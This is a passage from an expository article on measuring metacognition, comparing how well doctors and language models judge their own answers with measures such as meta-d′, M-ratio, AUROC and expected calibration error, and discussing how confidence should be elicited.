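We can sort confidence ratings the same way. The task is now to detect whether one's own answer is correct, so high confidence in a right answer counts as a hit and high confidence in a wrong answer counts as a false alarm. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain that these two rates should not go straight into the formula for d′, because the formula requires two bell curves of equal width. If the impressions of urgency follow such curves, the impressions behind right and wrong answers do not.

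The resulting error is large. A doctor might have a d′ of 2, no lean toward either answer, and perfect insight into how strong her evidence is. The formula gives 1.0 if she calls herself sure of 85% of her answers and 1.5 if she calls herself sure of only 16%. Her insight is the same both times, so the result still depends on general confidence, which the measure was supposed to exclude.

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau's alternative, meta-d′, estimates the d′ an ideal rater would need to produce the subject's confidence ratings. An ideal rater bases her confidence on the same impression as her answer, with no loss of information, and is surer the further that impression lies from her cutoff. Given her d′, her cutoff and the points at which she moves from one level of confidence to the next, the theory predicts how often her right and wrong answers will receive each rating. A computer tries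 different values of d′ until these predictions fit the subject's ratings as closely as possible. Dividing the best-fitting value, meta-d′, by the subject's real d′ gives the M-ratio.

Here are two doctors who both have a d′ of 2 and are right 84% of the time:

| | Sure when right | Sure when wrong | Meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal rater | 59% | 14% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rater | 59% | 31% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

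The ordinary rater makes no more mistakes than the ideal one, but she is sure of twice as many of them. An ideal rater with a d′ of only 1.2 would produce ratings like hers. Fleming and Lau interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the decision and the confidence rating, so her M-ratio of 0.6 would mean a loss of 40%.

Dividing meta-d′ by d′ matters because people's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones is limited by their knowledge of the task. Someone who guesses on every case is right half the time but can't tell which answers are right, so their low meta-d′ isn't evidence of poor self-monitoring. The M-ratio can exceed 1 when new information arrives between the answer and the rating, as when a doctor remembers something just after committing to a diagnosis.

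### What the headache study found

The doctors were right in 78.6% of cases and their average confidence was 87.5%, so they were overconfident by 8.9 points. Of the 52 doctors, 46 were more confident than accurate. The median doctor was only 4.0 points more confident on right answers than on wrong ones. The group's M-ratio was 0.598.

With a mean d′ of 1.77, that M-ratio implies a meta-d′ of about 1.06. A rater without a bias toward either answer would get 81% of cases right with a d′ of 1.77 and 70% with a d′ of 1.06. The doctors' confidence was therefore about as informative as that of an ideal rater who is noticeably less accurate at diagnosing headaches.

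The doctors had both problems, and subtracting 8.9 points from every rating would fix only the general overconfidence. Their average confidence on the urgent cases they missed was 84.2%. After the correction it would still be about 75%, and the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers would still be 4 points. They were also slightly more confident in their misses than in their false alarms (81.7%), even though sending someone home with a bleed in the brain is usually worse than ordering a needless scan.

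Their confidence also did not track the difficulty of the cases, much like the American internists'. Only 58% of the doctors were right on the typical vignette with a single warning sign, compared with about 87% on those with none or several. Average confidence was about the same for all three types.

### A correlation that comes from arithmetic

Lakhlifi and colleagues also report that the better doctors were less overconfident, with a correlation of −0.69 between accuracy and bias. This is largely the arithmetic behind the hard–easy effect again, with doctors in place of tests. If a doctor's accuracy $a$ is unrelated to their average confidence $f$, then

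$$\text{corr}(a,\,f-a) = \frac{-\,\text{sd}(a)}{\sqrt{\text{sd}(a)^2+\text{sd}(f)^2}}$$

If confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount, the correlation between accuracy and overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or −0.71. The study came close to both conditions. Across doctors, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was −0.07, and the middle half of the doctors spanned 7.3 points on confidence and 8.3 on accuracy. The study's correlation of −0.69 therefore adds almost nothing to the finding that more accurate doctors were no more confident than less accurate ones.

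Another correlation in the study holds up better: doctors with more overconfidence had a smaller confidence gap between right and wrong answers (−0.45). Accuracy is related to both measures, but controlling for it still leaves a correlation of about −0.36. Part of this remaining correlation may arise because confidence ratings stop at 100%, so a doctor who rates every answer above 95% can't show a gap of more than 5 points. When Lakhlifi and colleagues dropped three outlying doctors, the original correlation shrank to −0.33.

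Even if the link is real, poor insight may not be what makes people overconfident. *Skill and self-knowledge* examines this for the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of unskilled people to overrate themselves. It describes earlier experiments on movement and memory in which unskilled people had poorer insight, but their poorer insight did not seem to cause their inflated self-estimates.

### One estimate for all sixty cases

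After the last case, the doctors estimated what share of the 60 they had got right. Their estimates averaged 9.6 percentage points below their true accuracy. The same doctors were overconfident about individual decisions but underconfident about their overall accuracy, so whether doctors seem overconfident "in general" depends on which question they are asked.

One possible explanation is that people forget about lucky guesses. A doctor who felt sure of 60% of the cases and guessed the rest might answer 60%, even though half the guesses would be right, making the score 80%. But the result needs checking before anyone relies on it, because the paper also gives a median overall estimate of 83.3%, above the median accuracy of 78.3%. That is hard to reconcile with its statement that the median doctor underestimated their performance by 10 points.

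To test a model this way, evaluators would have to put all 60 cases into one conversation or show the model its own answers at the end. They usually put each question in a new conversation, where the model has no earlier answers to look back on.

### Three models and tens of thousands of sentences

Servajean and Servajean measured the M-ratio of the language models GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks, each with two possible answers. The models decided whether a phrase expressed a positive or a negative opinion, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. They gave each answer together with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The opinion task had 20,000 items, and the other two had 10,000 each.

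| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
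| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every M-ratio is below 1, so all three models did not use all their evidence when rating their confidence. The table also shows why AUROC, the usual score for sensitivity, can mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. GPT-5's AUROC drops from 0.87 on opinions to 0.73 on speech and writing, but its M-ratio hardly changes. GPT-5 used about the same share of its evidence on both tasks and had less evidence on the harder one, so the drop does not indicate a loss of insight. Across the nine rows, AUROC and d′ have a rank correlation of 0.9.

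The two scores can rank two results in opposite orders. DeepSeek's AUROC on opinions is well above Mistral's on speech and writing (0.80 against 0.67), but its M-ratio is lower (0.69 against 0.77).

A model can have a good M-ratio and still give confidence ratings that are of little use. On the missing "the", Mistral's M-ratio of 0.69 is higher than the French doctors' 0.598, but its AUROC is 0.55, so someone who used its ratings to pick out errors would do barely better than chance. Mistral wasn't good at the task, so it had little evidence to base its ratings on, and it effectively used only two of the five confidence levels. The M-ratio is the better measure of how well a model monitors itself, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on the ratings should look at AUROC.

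All nine M-ratios are above the doctors' 0.598, but this doesn't show that models have more insight than doctors, because sorting sentences is a very different task from deciding who needs a brain scan. Lakhlifi and colleagues describe the doctors' figure as typical of perception experiments and lower than is usual for memory experiments, so the task alone can change the M-ratio. A fair comparison would give models and doctors the same headache cases.

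### Telling the model that one mistake is costly

Servajean and Servajean also tested whether models change their cutoff when the stakes change. They repeated the three tasks with a prompt that described one of the two answers as high-risk. A sensible subject should then require strong evidence before giving that answer, just as a general practitioner warned about missed bleeds might stop sending people home.

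GPT-5 did this on every task. On speech and writing, its $c$ moved from −0.13 with no warning to 1.00 when the prompt warned about one answer, and to −1.21 when it warned about the other. If its d′ had stayed at 2.3, the first shift would have reduced how often it gave the risky answer from 90% to 56% of the cases where that answer was right, and from 15% to 2% of the cases where that answer was wrong. The other two models moved less. On the same task, DeepSeek's $c$ ranged from −0.43 to 0.23, and Mistral's barely changed after one of the warnings, from 0.17 to 0.15.

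A shift in the cutoff isn't enough to show that a model can identify its doubtful answers, because it could also avoid the risky answer by switching at random. But random switching would lower d′. If GPT-5 had cut its risky answers from 90% to 56% by switching at random, its d′ would have fallen from 2.3 to about 1.5, a drop of 37%. The actual difference was 18%, which suggests that it mostly switched the answers it had least evidence for. The evidence for this is weaker with the missing "the", where GPT-5's d′ differed by 41% between having no warning and having one.

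### Questions with more than two possible answers

The headache study and the sentence tasks all offered two options, unlike most diagnosis and most questions people ask a chatbot. Cacioli (2026) ran into this problem in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* and had to correct the results. The study gave 8,000 factual questions to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, at seven settings of randomness, which produced 224,000 answers. It measured confidence as the average log probability of the answer's tokens.

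An early version reported M-ratios. But a model that writes out the name of a river hasn't chosen between two alternatives, so there is no separate d′ to divide by. The early version treated "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, which meant that the same table of ratings produced both d′ and meta-d′. The ratio then comes out near 1 whatever the model's insight. Cacioli replaced it with a measure based on information theory, which needs no bell curves and works with any number of possible answers:

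$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the model's confidence, and the numerator is how much seeing it reduces that uncertainty. Model A would score 0 because its confidence is always 80%. Model B would score 1 because its 95% and 75% ratings perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. The idea comes from Dayan's *Metacognitive Information Theory* (2023).

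The four models scored from 0.15 for Gemma-2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3. These differences mattered in practice when Cacioli kept only the half of the answers with the highest confidence. Llama's accuracy rose by 26 points, from 48% to 74%, while Gemma's rose by 17, from 63% to 80%. AUROC put the four models in the same order, so on this evidence the new measure is no better for ranking them.

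It also doesn't replace the M-ratio, because it doesn't adjust for how much insight is possible on the task. The ideal rater with a d′ of 2, who can say only "sure" or "unsure", would score 0.13, and the ordinary rater about 0.05. An M-ratio of 1 means that no more insight was available, but a score of 0.13 on this measure can be perfect or poor, depending on the task and the rating scale.

Cacioli also corrected the marking. A computer program had compared each answer with a list of accepted ones, and it often rejected right answers that came inside a longer sentence. Human checks found that it had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence fell from the most informative of the four models to the third most informative. An earlier headline result, that more accurate models had less informative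 confidence, no longer held. The rank correlation went from −1.00 to −0.80 on one set of questions and to zero on the other, and with only four models even −0.80 is weak evidence. Marking errors are especially harmful to this kind of research because a right answer marked as wrong looks exactly like a failure to notice a mistake.

Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (AAAI 2025), kept the two-option format by pairing the right answer to each multiple-choice question with each of the wrong ones, in both orders. They then calculated a ratio much like the M-ratio and averaged it over eight sets of questions. When the models stated their confidence, the average was 0.25 for LLaMA2-70B, 0.32 for GPT-3.5 and 0.36 for GPT-4. When the researchers instead measured confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agreed, the averages were 0.38, 0.60 and 0.72, so changing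 only the measure of confidence doubled GPT-4's ratio.

Wang and colleagues present their steady scores as proof that the ratio doesn't depend on task difficulty. GPT-4's eight scores for repeated answers, on subjects from school mathematics to professional medicine, all fall between 0.718 and 0.727, which is probably too narrow a range. Servajean and Servajean used 10,000 sentences to test GPT-5 on speech and writing, and their 95% interval for its M-ratio still ran from 0.81 to 0.92. At that level of precision, Wang and colleagues would need roughly a million questions in each subject to get scores as consistent as GPT-4's, even if its true ratio were identical in all eight. This is only a rough check because the calculations differ in detail, but it suggests that the fitting procedure keeps the scores close together. The ranking of the three models may still be right.

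### How cleanly the M-ratio separates the two problems

The best test of these measures is *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025), which compared 17 of them on six large sets of human data, all from two-choice tasks. An ideal measure would give a person the same score on easy and hard versions of a task. AUROC was 2.3 standard deviations higher on the easy version, while the M-ratio was only 0.18 lower, a slight overcorrection. When Rahnev recoded people's ratings to make them look more or less confident overall, the M-ratio was 0.27 standard deviations higher in the more confident version. The M-ratio therefore separates error detection from general confidence well but not completely, and a small difference in M-ratio between a confident model and a cautious one may not reflect a difference in how well they notice their own errors.

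The M-ratio also needs a lot of data. When Rahnev split people's answers into halves and compared the scores, the average correlation for the 17 measures was 0.42 with 50 trials and 0.86 with 100. Scores from different days agreed much less. The M-ratio's correlation across days was only 0.42 even with 400 trials. So sixty vignettes are too few to tell which of the French doctors has the most insight. Lakhlifi and colleagues estimated a single M-ratio for the whole group, which is safer because it pools more than 3,000 decisions.

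The number of errors matters as much as the number of questions. At 78.6% accuracy, a doctor makes about 13 mistakes in 60 cases, and only those 13 show how confident the doctor is when wrong. The problem is worse with strong models. GPT-5 answered about 91% of the 2,000 medical questions correctly in Boie and colleagues' study, which leaves fewer than 180 errors, or about nine per specialty. The formula for d′ also fails when a rate is 0% or 100%, because $z$ is then infinite. Four of the French doctors had no false alarms, so Lakhlifi and colleagues counted one for each of them to calculate d′.

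Confidence ratings can also cluster at the top of the scale. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 12 factual questions, and it gave 100% confidence on eleven and 95% on the other. No formula can determine from such uniform ratings how well the model notices its own errors. On another set of 24 questions, where the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, its confidence rose with its accuracy, so it does not always give uniform ratings.

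The theory assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, and the headache cases probably break this assumption. The non-urgent vignettes had no warning signs, while the urgent ones had one to three, so impressions of the urgent cases are likely to have varied more. Fleming and Lau also assume that all cases are about equally hard, and Rahnev warns that mixing levels of difficulty can change the scores considerably. Some versions of the theory allow unequal widths, and an evaluator could apply one alongside the standard version to see whether the conclusion changes.

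A simpler approach avoids the curves. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) let 20 models keep or withdraw each answer after giving it, and compared how often they withdrew wrong and right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers and was no more likely to withdraw the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers 39 percentage points more often than right ones. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers although nearly all of them were right, which is an extreme lack of confidence rather than a failure to notice errors. The method can't fully separate the two problems, because a model confident enough to keep every answer gets a difference of zero even if it has a good idea of which answers are weak.

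To test a medical model, an evaluator could build directly on the French design. Triage is already a choice between two options, as are many other clinical decisions, such as whether to admit a patient or whether a scan shows a fracture. The cases should be hard enough that the model gets about a quarter of them wrong, and similar enough in difficulty to suit the theory. A set of 1,000 such cases would produce about 250 errors to study. Running the same 60 vignettes many times would not be a substitute, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and the evaluator would learn a lot about very few errors.

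## How should confidence be asked for?

The American internists rated their confidence from 0 to 10, while the French doctors moved a slider that started at a random guess. If a different way of asking would have changed their ratings, part of the overconfidence in those studies comes from how they were asked rather than from the doctors. The same is true of models, but an evaluator can try a new way of asking on a model far more easily than on a hundred doctors.

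### Asking doctors whether they would seek help

In *Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?*, Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005) measured confidence without asking for percentages. They wrote two- to four-page summaries of 36 difficult cases and gave nine to each of 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists. Participants listed possible diagnoses for each case and rated how likely they would be, at that moment, to seek help with the diagnosis. According to *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005), the rating ran from 1 to 4, and the summaries often left out the biopsy or scan that would have settled the diagnosis.

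An answer counted as right if the true diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list. Confidence and correctness matched when a participant was right and felt no need for help, or was wrong and wanted it.

| | Students | Residents | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| True diagnosis on the list | about 26% | 44% | 50% |
| Confidence matched correctness | 78% | 63% | 64% |
| Kappa | 0.349 | 0.227 | 0.285 |
| Mismatches that were overconfident | 25% | 41% | 36% |

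(The students' 26% follows from the overall average of 40%.)

The students' 78% is less impressive than it looks. They were wrong about 74% of the time, so a student who wanted help with every case would have scored 74%. Kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

On the kappa scale, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. All three groups scored well below 0.5, and the students' lead over the faculty shrank from 14 percentage points to a kappa difference of 0.06.

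In the published figures, the faculty's confidence did not match whether they were correct in 36 of every 100 cases. They were underconfident in 23 of these and overconfident in 13. The faculty were wrong in 50 cases, including those 13, so they would have gone without help in about a quarter of the cases where they needed it.

Unlike the doctors in the earlier studies, all three groups leaned towards underconfidence. This may be partly because the study asked about seeking help, and the answer depends on the stakes and on how easy it is to ask, as well as on confidence. A doctor who is 80% sure may still want a colleague's opinion if the other 20% includes a cancer, and if she turns out to be right, the study counts her caution as underconfidence.

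A model's stated confidence may be a similar mixture. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), researchers recorded the internal activity of the model Gemma 4 after it had answered but before it saw a prompt that let it abstain. This activity predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer (AUROC 0.94) much better than it predicted whether the answer was right (AUROC 0.66). They concluded that stated confidence is partly a report of readiness to commit. A percentage given by a model may therefore not be an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

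### One diagnosis or a list

Friedman and colleagues also gave credit if the correct disease appeared anywhere on a doctor's list, but their question about help was about reaching a single diagnosis. A doctor who lists the right disease among five candidates has good reason to want help, and this too would count as underconfidence.

Aiyer and colleagues found that 24 of their 77 studies let clinicians enter several diagnoses. Some recorded confidence in each diagnosis, and others recorded confidence in the list as a whole. This choice can create or remove a large bias. Suppose a doctor names three diagnoses for each of 100 patients and rates her confidence in them at 50%, 30% and 10%. If the first is right for 50 patients, the second for 30 and the third for 10, her ratings are perfectly calibrated.

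| Confidence taken from | Counted as right if | Confidence | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis | First is right | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| First diagnosis | Any is right | 50% | 90% | −40 points |
| Whole list | Any is right | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Whole list | First is right | 90% | 50% | +40 points |

The same doctor is well calibrated, badly underconfident or badly overconfident, depending on how her answers are marked. She could also raise her accuracy in the second and third rows by adding a few more diseases to every list.

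The effect is smaller in real data but still large. In *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy*, rheumatologists put the correct diagnosis first in 42 of 132 assessments and among their top three in 55. Their average stated probability of being right was 61% when the correct diagnosis was in the top three, 55% when it wasn't, and about 57.5% overall. They were therefore overconfident by 26 percentage points if only the first diagnosis counts and by 16 if any of the three does.

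Scoring each diagnosis as a separate prediction avoids the mismatch but makes bias uninformative. If three ratings always add up to 100% and the right disease is always on the list, average confidence and average accuracy are both one third, however bad the ratings are. For example, someone who gives 90%, 5% and 5% to three equally likely diseases has a bias of zero and an ECE of 0.38.

Models can also produce ranked lists of guesses with probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that for models trained on human feedback, these lists can be better calibrated than raw token probabilities, though no wording of the request reliably removes overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for multiple-choice questions, in which the model rates its confidence in each of the four options in turn.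 An evaluator can then check, without an answer key, whether the four ratings add up to about 100%.

### Words, numbers and the bottom of the scale

Most of the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed measured confidence with numbers. Three used verbal expressions, and four used visual analogue scales, on which the clinician marks a point along a line.

Researchers need to convert verbal confidence ratings into percentages before comparing them with accuracy. *Sensitivity for multimorbidity* relies on an experiment by Franziska Bocklisch, in which 121 people's typical values were 96% for "certain", 84% for "very probable", 68% for "probable", 51% for "possible" and 12% for "improbable". On this conversion, a doctor who is "certain" every time and wrong in one case out of 25 is perfectly calibrated. A model may not use the words the same way as those 121 people. Attaching numbers to the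 words doesn't remove the need for conversion. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* used a scale from −4 ("practically impossible") to +4 ("practically certain"), which orders the ratings but gives no percentage for +2 ("quite probable").

A percentage scale that starts at 0% doesn't suit every question. On a yes-or-no question, a guess is right half the time, so 0% would mean being sure that one's own answer is wrong. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) set and labelled the lowest rating to suit each task. It was 50% ("Toss-Up") for picking the winner of a football game, 20% ("Random Guess") for picking an Oscar winner from five nominees, and 0% ("No Chance") for naming what a sketch showed, where the possible answers are endless. The dermatologists and trainees in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in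 dermatology* used a scale that started at 33%, the chance level for three options.

The scale's starting point also affects the answers of people who give the question little thought. Someone who always chooses the middle reports 50% on a scale from 0 to 100 and 75% on a scale from 50 to 100.

Even with a fixed confidence scale, the form of the question affects measured overconfidence. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026) asked 87 people and GPT-4, now an old model, general-knowledge questions about Japan in three forms, always with confidence from 0 to 100%. People were 73% right and 72% confident on yes-or-no questions, and 52% right and 56% confident on open ones. GPT-4 was 87% right and 95% confident on yes-or-no questions, and 78% right and 93% confident on open ones. Its overconfidence was 8 points on yes-or-no questions and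 15 on open ones.

### Round numbers

Evaluators usually ask models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested whether that is a good scale. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The models answered and rated their confidence in the same reply. The numbers on the scale varied, but the lowest always meant "no confidence at all" and the highest always meant "absolute certainty".

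On the standard scale, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 most often gave a confidence of 95, and 85% of those answers were correct. Gemini gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were correct.

The models still preferred round numbers on unusual scales. On a scale from 3 to 38, at least 58% of every model's ratings were multiples of five, although only 7 of the 36 whole numbers in that range are. The share of ratings clearly outside the allowed range on that scale went from 9% for GPT-5.2 to 21% for the smallest Qwen model. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' ratings mostly stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range.

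*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found the same clustering on 2,487 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. All the models gave ratings above 80, in multiples of five, whether or not the answer was right.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. They tested five scales on these six models and a seventh, and all seven had their highest meta-d′ and M-ratio on that one:

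| M-ratio | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

GPT-5.2's meta-d′ rose from 1.84 on the standard scale to 1.92 on the 0–20 scale. This advantage stayed the same when the researchers reversed the labels at the ends of the scale or told the model to act as a well-calibrated forecaster.

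There are good reasons to doubt that the 0–20 scale is better. Dai and Wang count a rating as "high" if it lies above a fixed cut, 90% or 95% of the way up the scale, and put the resulting hit and false alarm rates into the formula for d′. Fleming and Lau warn against this shortcut because the result changes with how often the subject is sure. With the 90% cut, "high" also means something different on each scale: 5 on the shortest, 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale, and 91 or above on the standard one. The differences in the table could come from these changes in the cut. Dai and Wang also compute d′ from the confidence ratings, so their M-ratio isn't comparable with the French doctors'.

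ECE needs no such cut, and it also fell on the 0–20 scale. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054. But that calculation used bins of equal width, which handle clustered ratings badly. With bins that each held the same number of answers, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. The size of LLaMA-4-Maverick's improvement also shrank, from 0.033 with equal-width bins to 0.003 with equal-count bins.

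Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. If Gemini said 100 so often and was right on 79% of those answers, against 78% of all its answers, its ratings can't have separated right answers from wrong ones very well. Even if its lower ratings had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, its AUROC could not have been above about 0.65 on any of the three question sets, but the paper reports an average of 0.79. Other studies support the clustering, but the case for the 0–20 scale needs a replication that compares the scales by AUROC.

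### Stated numbers, token probabilities and repeated answers

An evaluator can avoid the scale by reading the model's token probabilities, or by asking the question several times and measuring how often the answers agree. Stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities. However, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one comparison in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and another in which agreement among repeated answers did better than stated confidence. Its own experiments show that which measure does best can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are the same.

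On the medical exam questions, token probabilities had a clear advantage. In every model, they were above 80% significantly more often for right answers than for wrong ones, and when a model was wrong, its probability was often spread over several options. They were still far from calibrated, and GPT-4's median token probability was 100%. For tasks that run over several messages, such as twenty questions, *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) found that agreement across repeated answers was a strong default method for calibration, while stated confidence was typically off by 40 to 80 points.

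A model's stated confidence matters even when another source gives better numbers. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication*, Steyvers and Peters argue that the true test of a model's metacognition is to have it express its own confidence, since otherwise an outside observer is inferring the uncertainty. A good test would record all three measures for the same answers. If a model's token probabilities are informative but its stated numbers are useless, the problem is communication, whereas a model for which all three are useless may have nothing to communicate.

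### Before the answer or after it

Medical researchers have seldom varied when they ask for confidence. Most of the studies in Aiyer and colleagues' review measured it at diagnosis or shortly afterwards, and only five recorded it before the final diagnosis.

For a model, confidence before and after answering are estimates of different things. *CALIBER* (2026) defines the first as the chance that the model will solve the question, and the second as the chance that the answer it has now given is right. Suppose a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. Before it starts, 60% is the right confidence. Afterwards, the right confidence is near 100% for the good attempts and near 0% for the bad ones, provided that the working shows which is which. Averaged over many attempts, the later ratings should still come to 60%:

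$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,p_{\text{after}} \mid \text{question}\,] = p_{\text{before}}$$

This gives evaluators another check that works without knowing the correct answer.

Asking for confidence after the answer rather than before it seems to help a little. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on 1,800 questions per subject. In nearly every setting, the later rating was better calibrated and predicted correctness better, but the gains were mostly modest. They were largest in mathematics, where writing out a solution can reveal a mistake.

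The evaluator can ask for the later rating in the same reply or in a new message. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether a model forms its confidence while answering or only when asked for it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that the model computes a confidence value as it writes the answer, stores it, and retrieves it when asked. If so, waiting for the next message should make little difference by itself.

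*Not One Belief* (2026) partly supports this. The probability a model assigned to its answer being true hardly changed when the researchers asked again in a later message. Stated confidence did change, but mostly in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It changed with the number of messages, not the evidence in them. The content of the later message can matter more than the delay. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) found that persuasive follow-up messages made calibration much worse, so a request for confidence should not hint that the answer is wrong.

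Repeating questions within a conversation is riskier. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) compared repeats within a conversation with independent repeats. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence changed differently in the two conditions, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemini's expected calibration error stayed at about 0.33 within a conversation but fell from 0.327 to 0.005 on the second independent repeat. Because the model has no memory of the first independent repeat, this drop probably comes from the procedure rather than the model.

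### Estimates for a whole test

Cash and colleagues asked for confidence in each answer and for an estimate of the total number of right answers. In three of their five studies, people and models estimated the total twice, once after a short practice round with feedback and once after the main task. The table shows two of these studies. The first had 20 sketches to identify, and the second had 30 two-option questions about an unnamed American university, written so nobody could look up the answers.

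| | Right answers | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUROC of single ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketches (20)** | | | | |
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 0.79 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.74 |
| **University (30)** | | | | |
| People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 0.58 |
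| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 0.54 |

People's estimates moved towards the truth in both studies, although the improvement in their average error on the university questions could be due to chance. Most of the models became more confident after the task. Gemini predicted it would recognize 10 of 20 sketches, recognized about one, and then estimated that it had recognized more than 14. Cash and colleagues conclude that models largely fail to learn from their own performance, perhaps because they have no equivalent of noticing that an answer was hard to recall. Haiku was an exception and improved in both studies that included it. People didn't always improve. In a third study, which used 22 trivia questions with two options each, they got an average of 11.5 right but afterwards estimated 9.7, fewer than the 11 expected from guessing.

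These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their individual scores are a poor guide to current models. The last column is more lasting evidence, because it shows that estimating the total score and rating single answers are separate abilities. Sonnet's first estimate of its total on the university questions was off by about one question on average, yet its ratings of single answers were almost useless for finding its errors. Gemini's estimates of its total on the sketches were wildly wrong, but its single ratings separated right from wrong guesses fairly well.

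A model's confidence ratings on individual questions should also agree with its estimate of its total score. If its ratings on 20 questions average 70%, its estimate should be 14 right answers. The French doctors would have failed this check because they were overconfident case by case and underconfident overall.

### Which checks to run on a model

Comparing different ways of asking for confidence is hard with doctors, because a doctor who sees the same case twice remembers it. Researchers therefore need a separate group for each version. With a model, an evaluator can start a new conversation for each version and reuse the same questions. Asking 1,000 questions on each of two confidence scales, with the rating either before or after the answer, would produce 4,000 replies. The evaluator should also report accuracy for each version, since asking for a rating first may change the answers.

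Both scales should define their endpoints as chances of being right. For a two-option question, the instruction could say that 50% means a pure guess and 100% means the answer is never wrong. With Dai and Wang's label "no confidence at all", a model guessing among four options could reasonably answer either 0 or 25, and converting ratings to probabilities depends on which meaning it used. The model should estimate its total in conversations separate from the main test, so that earlier answers don't affect later ratings.

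If changing the scale shifts one model's score by more than the gap between two models, their scores are comparable only when both were tested on the same scale. In Dai and Wang's table, Qwen3-235B has a slightly higher M-ratio than LLaMA-4-Scout on all five scales. But if one laboratory tested Qwen on the standard scale and another tested Scout on a scale from 0 to 20, they would report 0.78 and 0.83, and Scout would wrongly appear to be better at judging its own answers.

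## Does confidence move correctly as evidence arrives?

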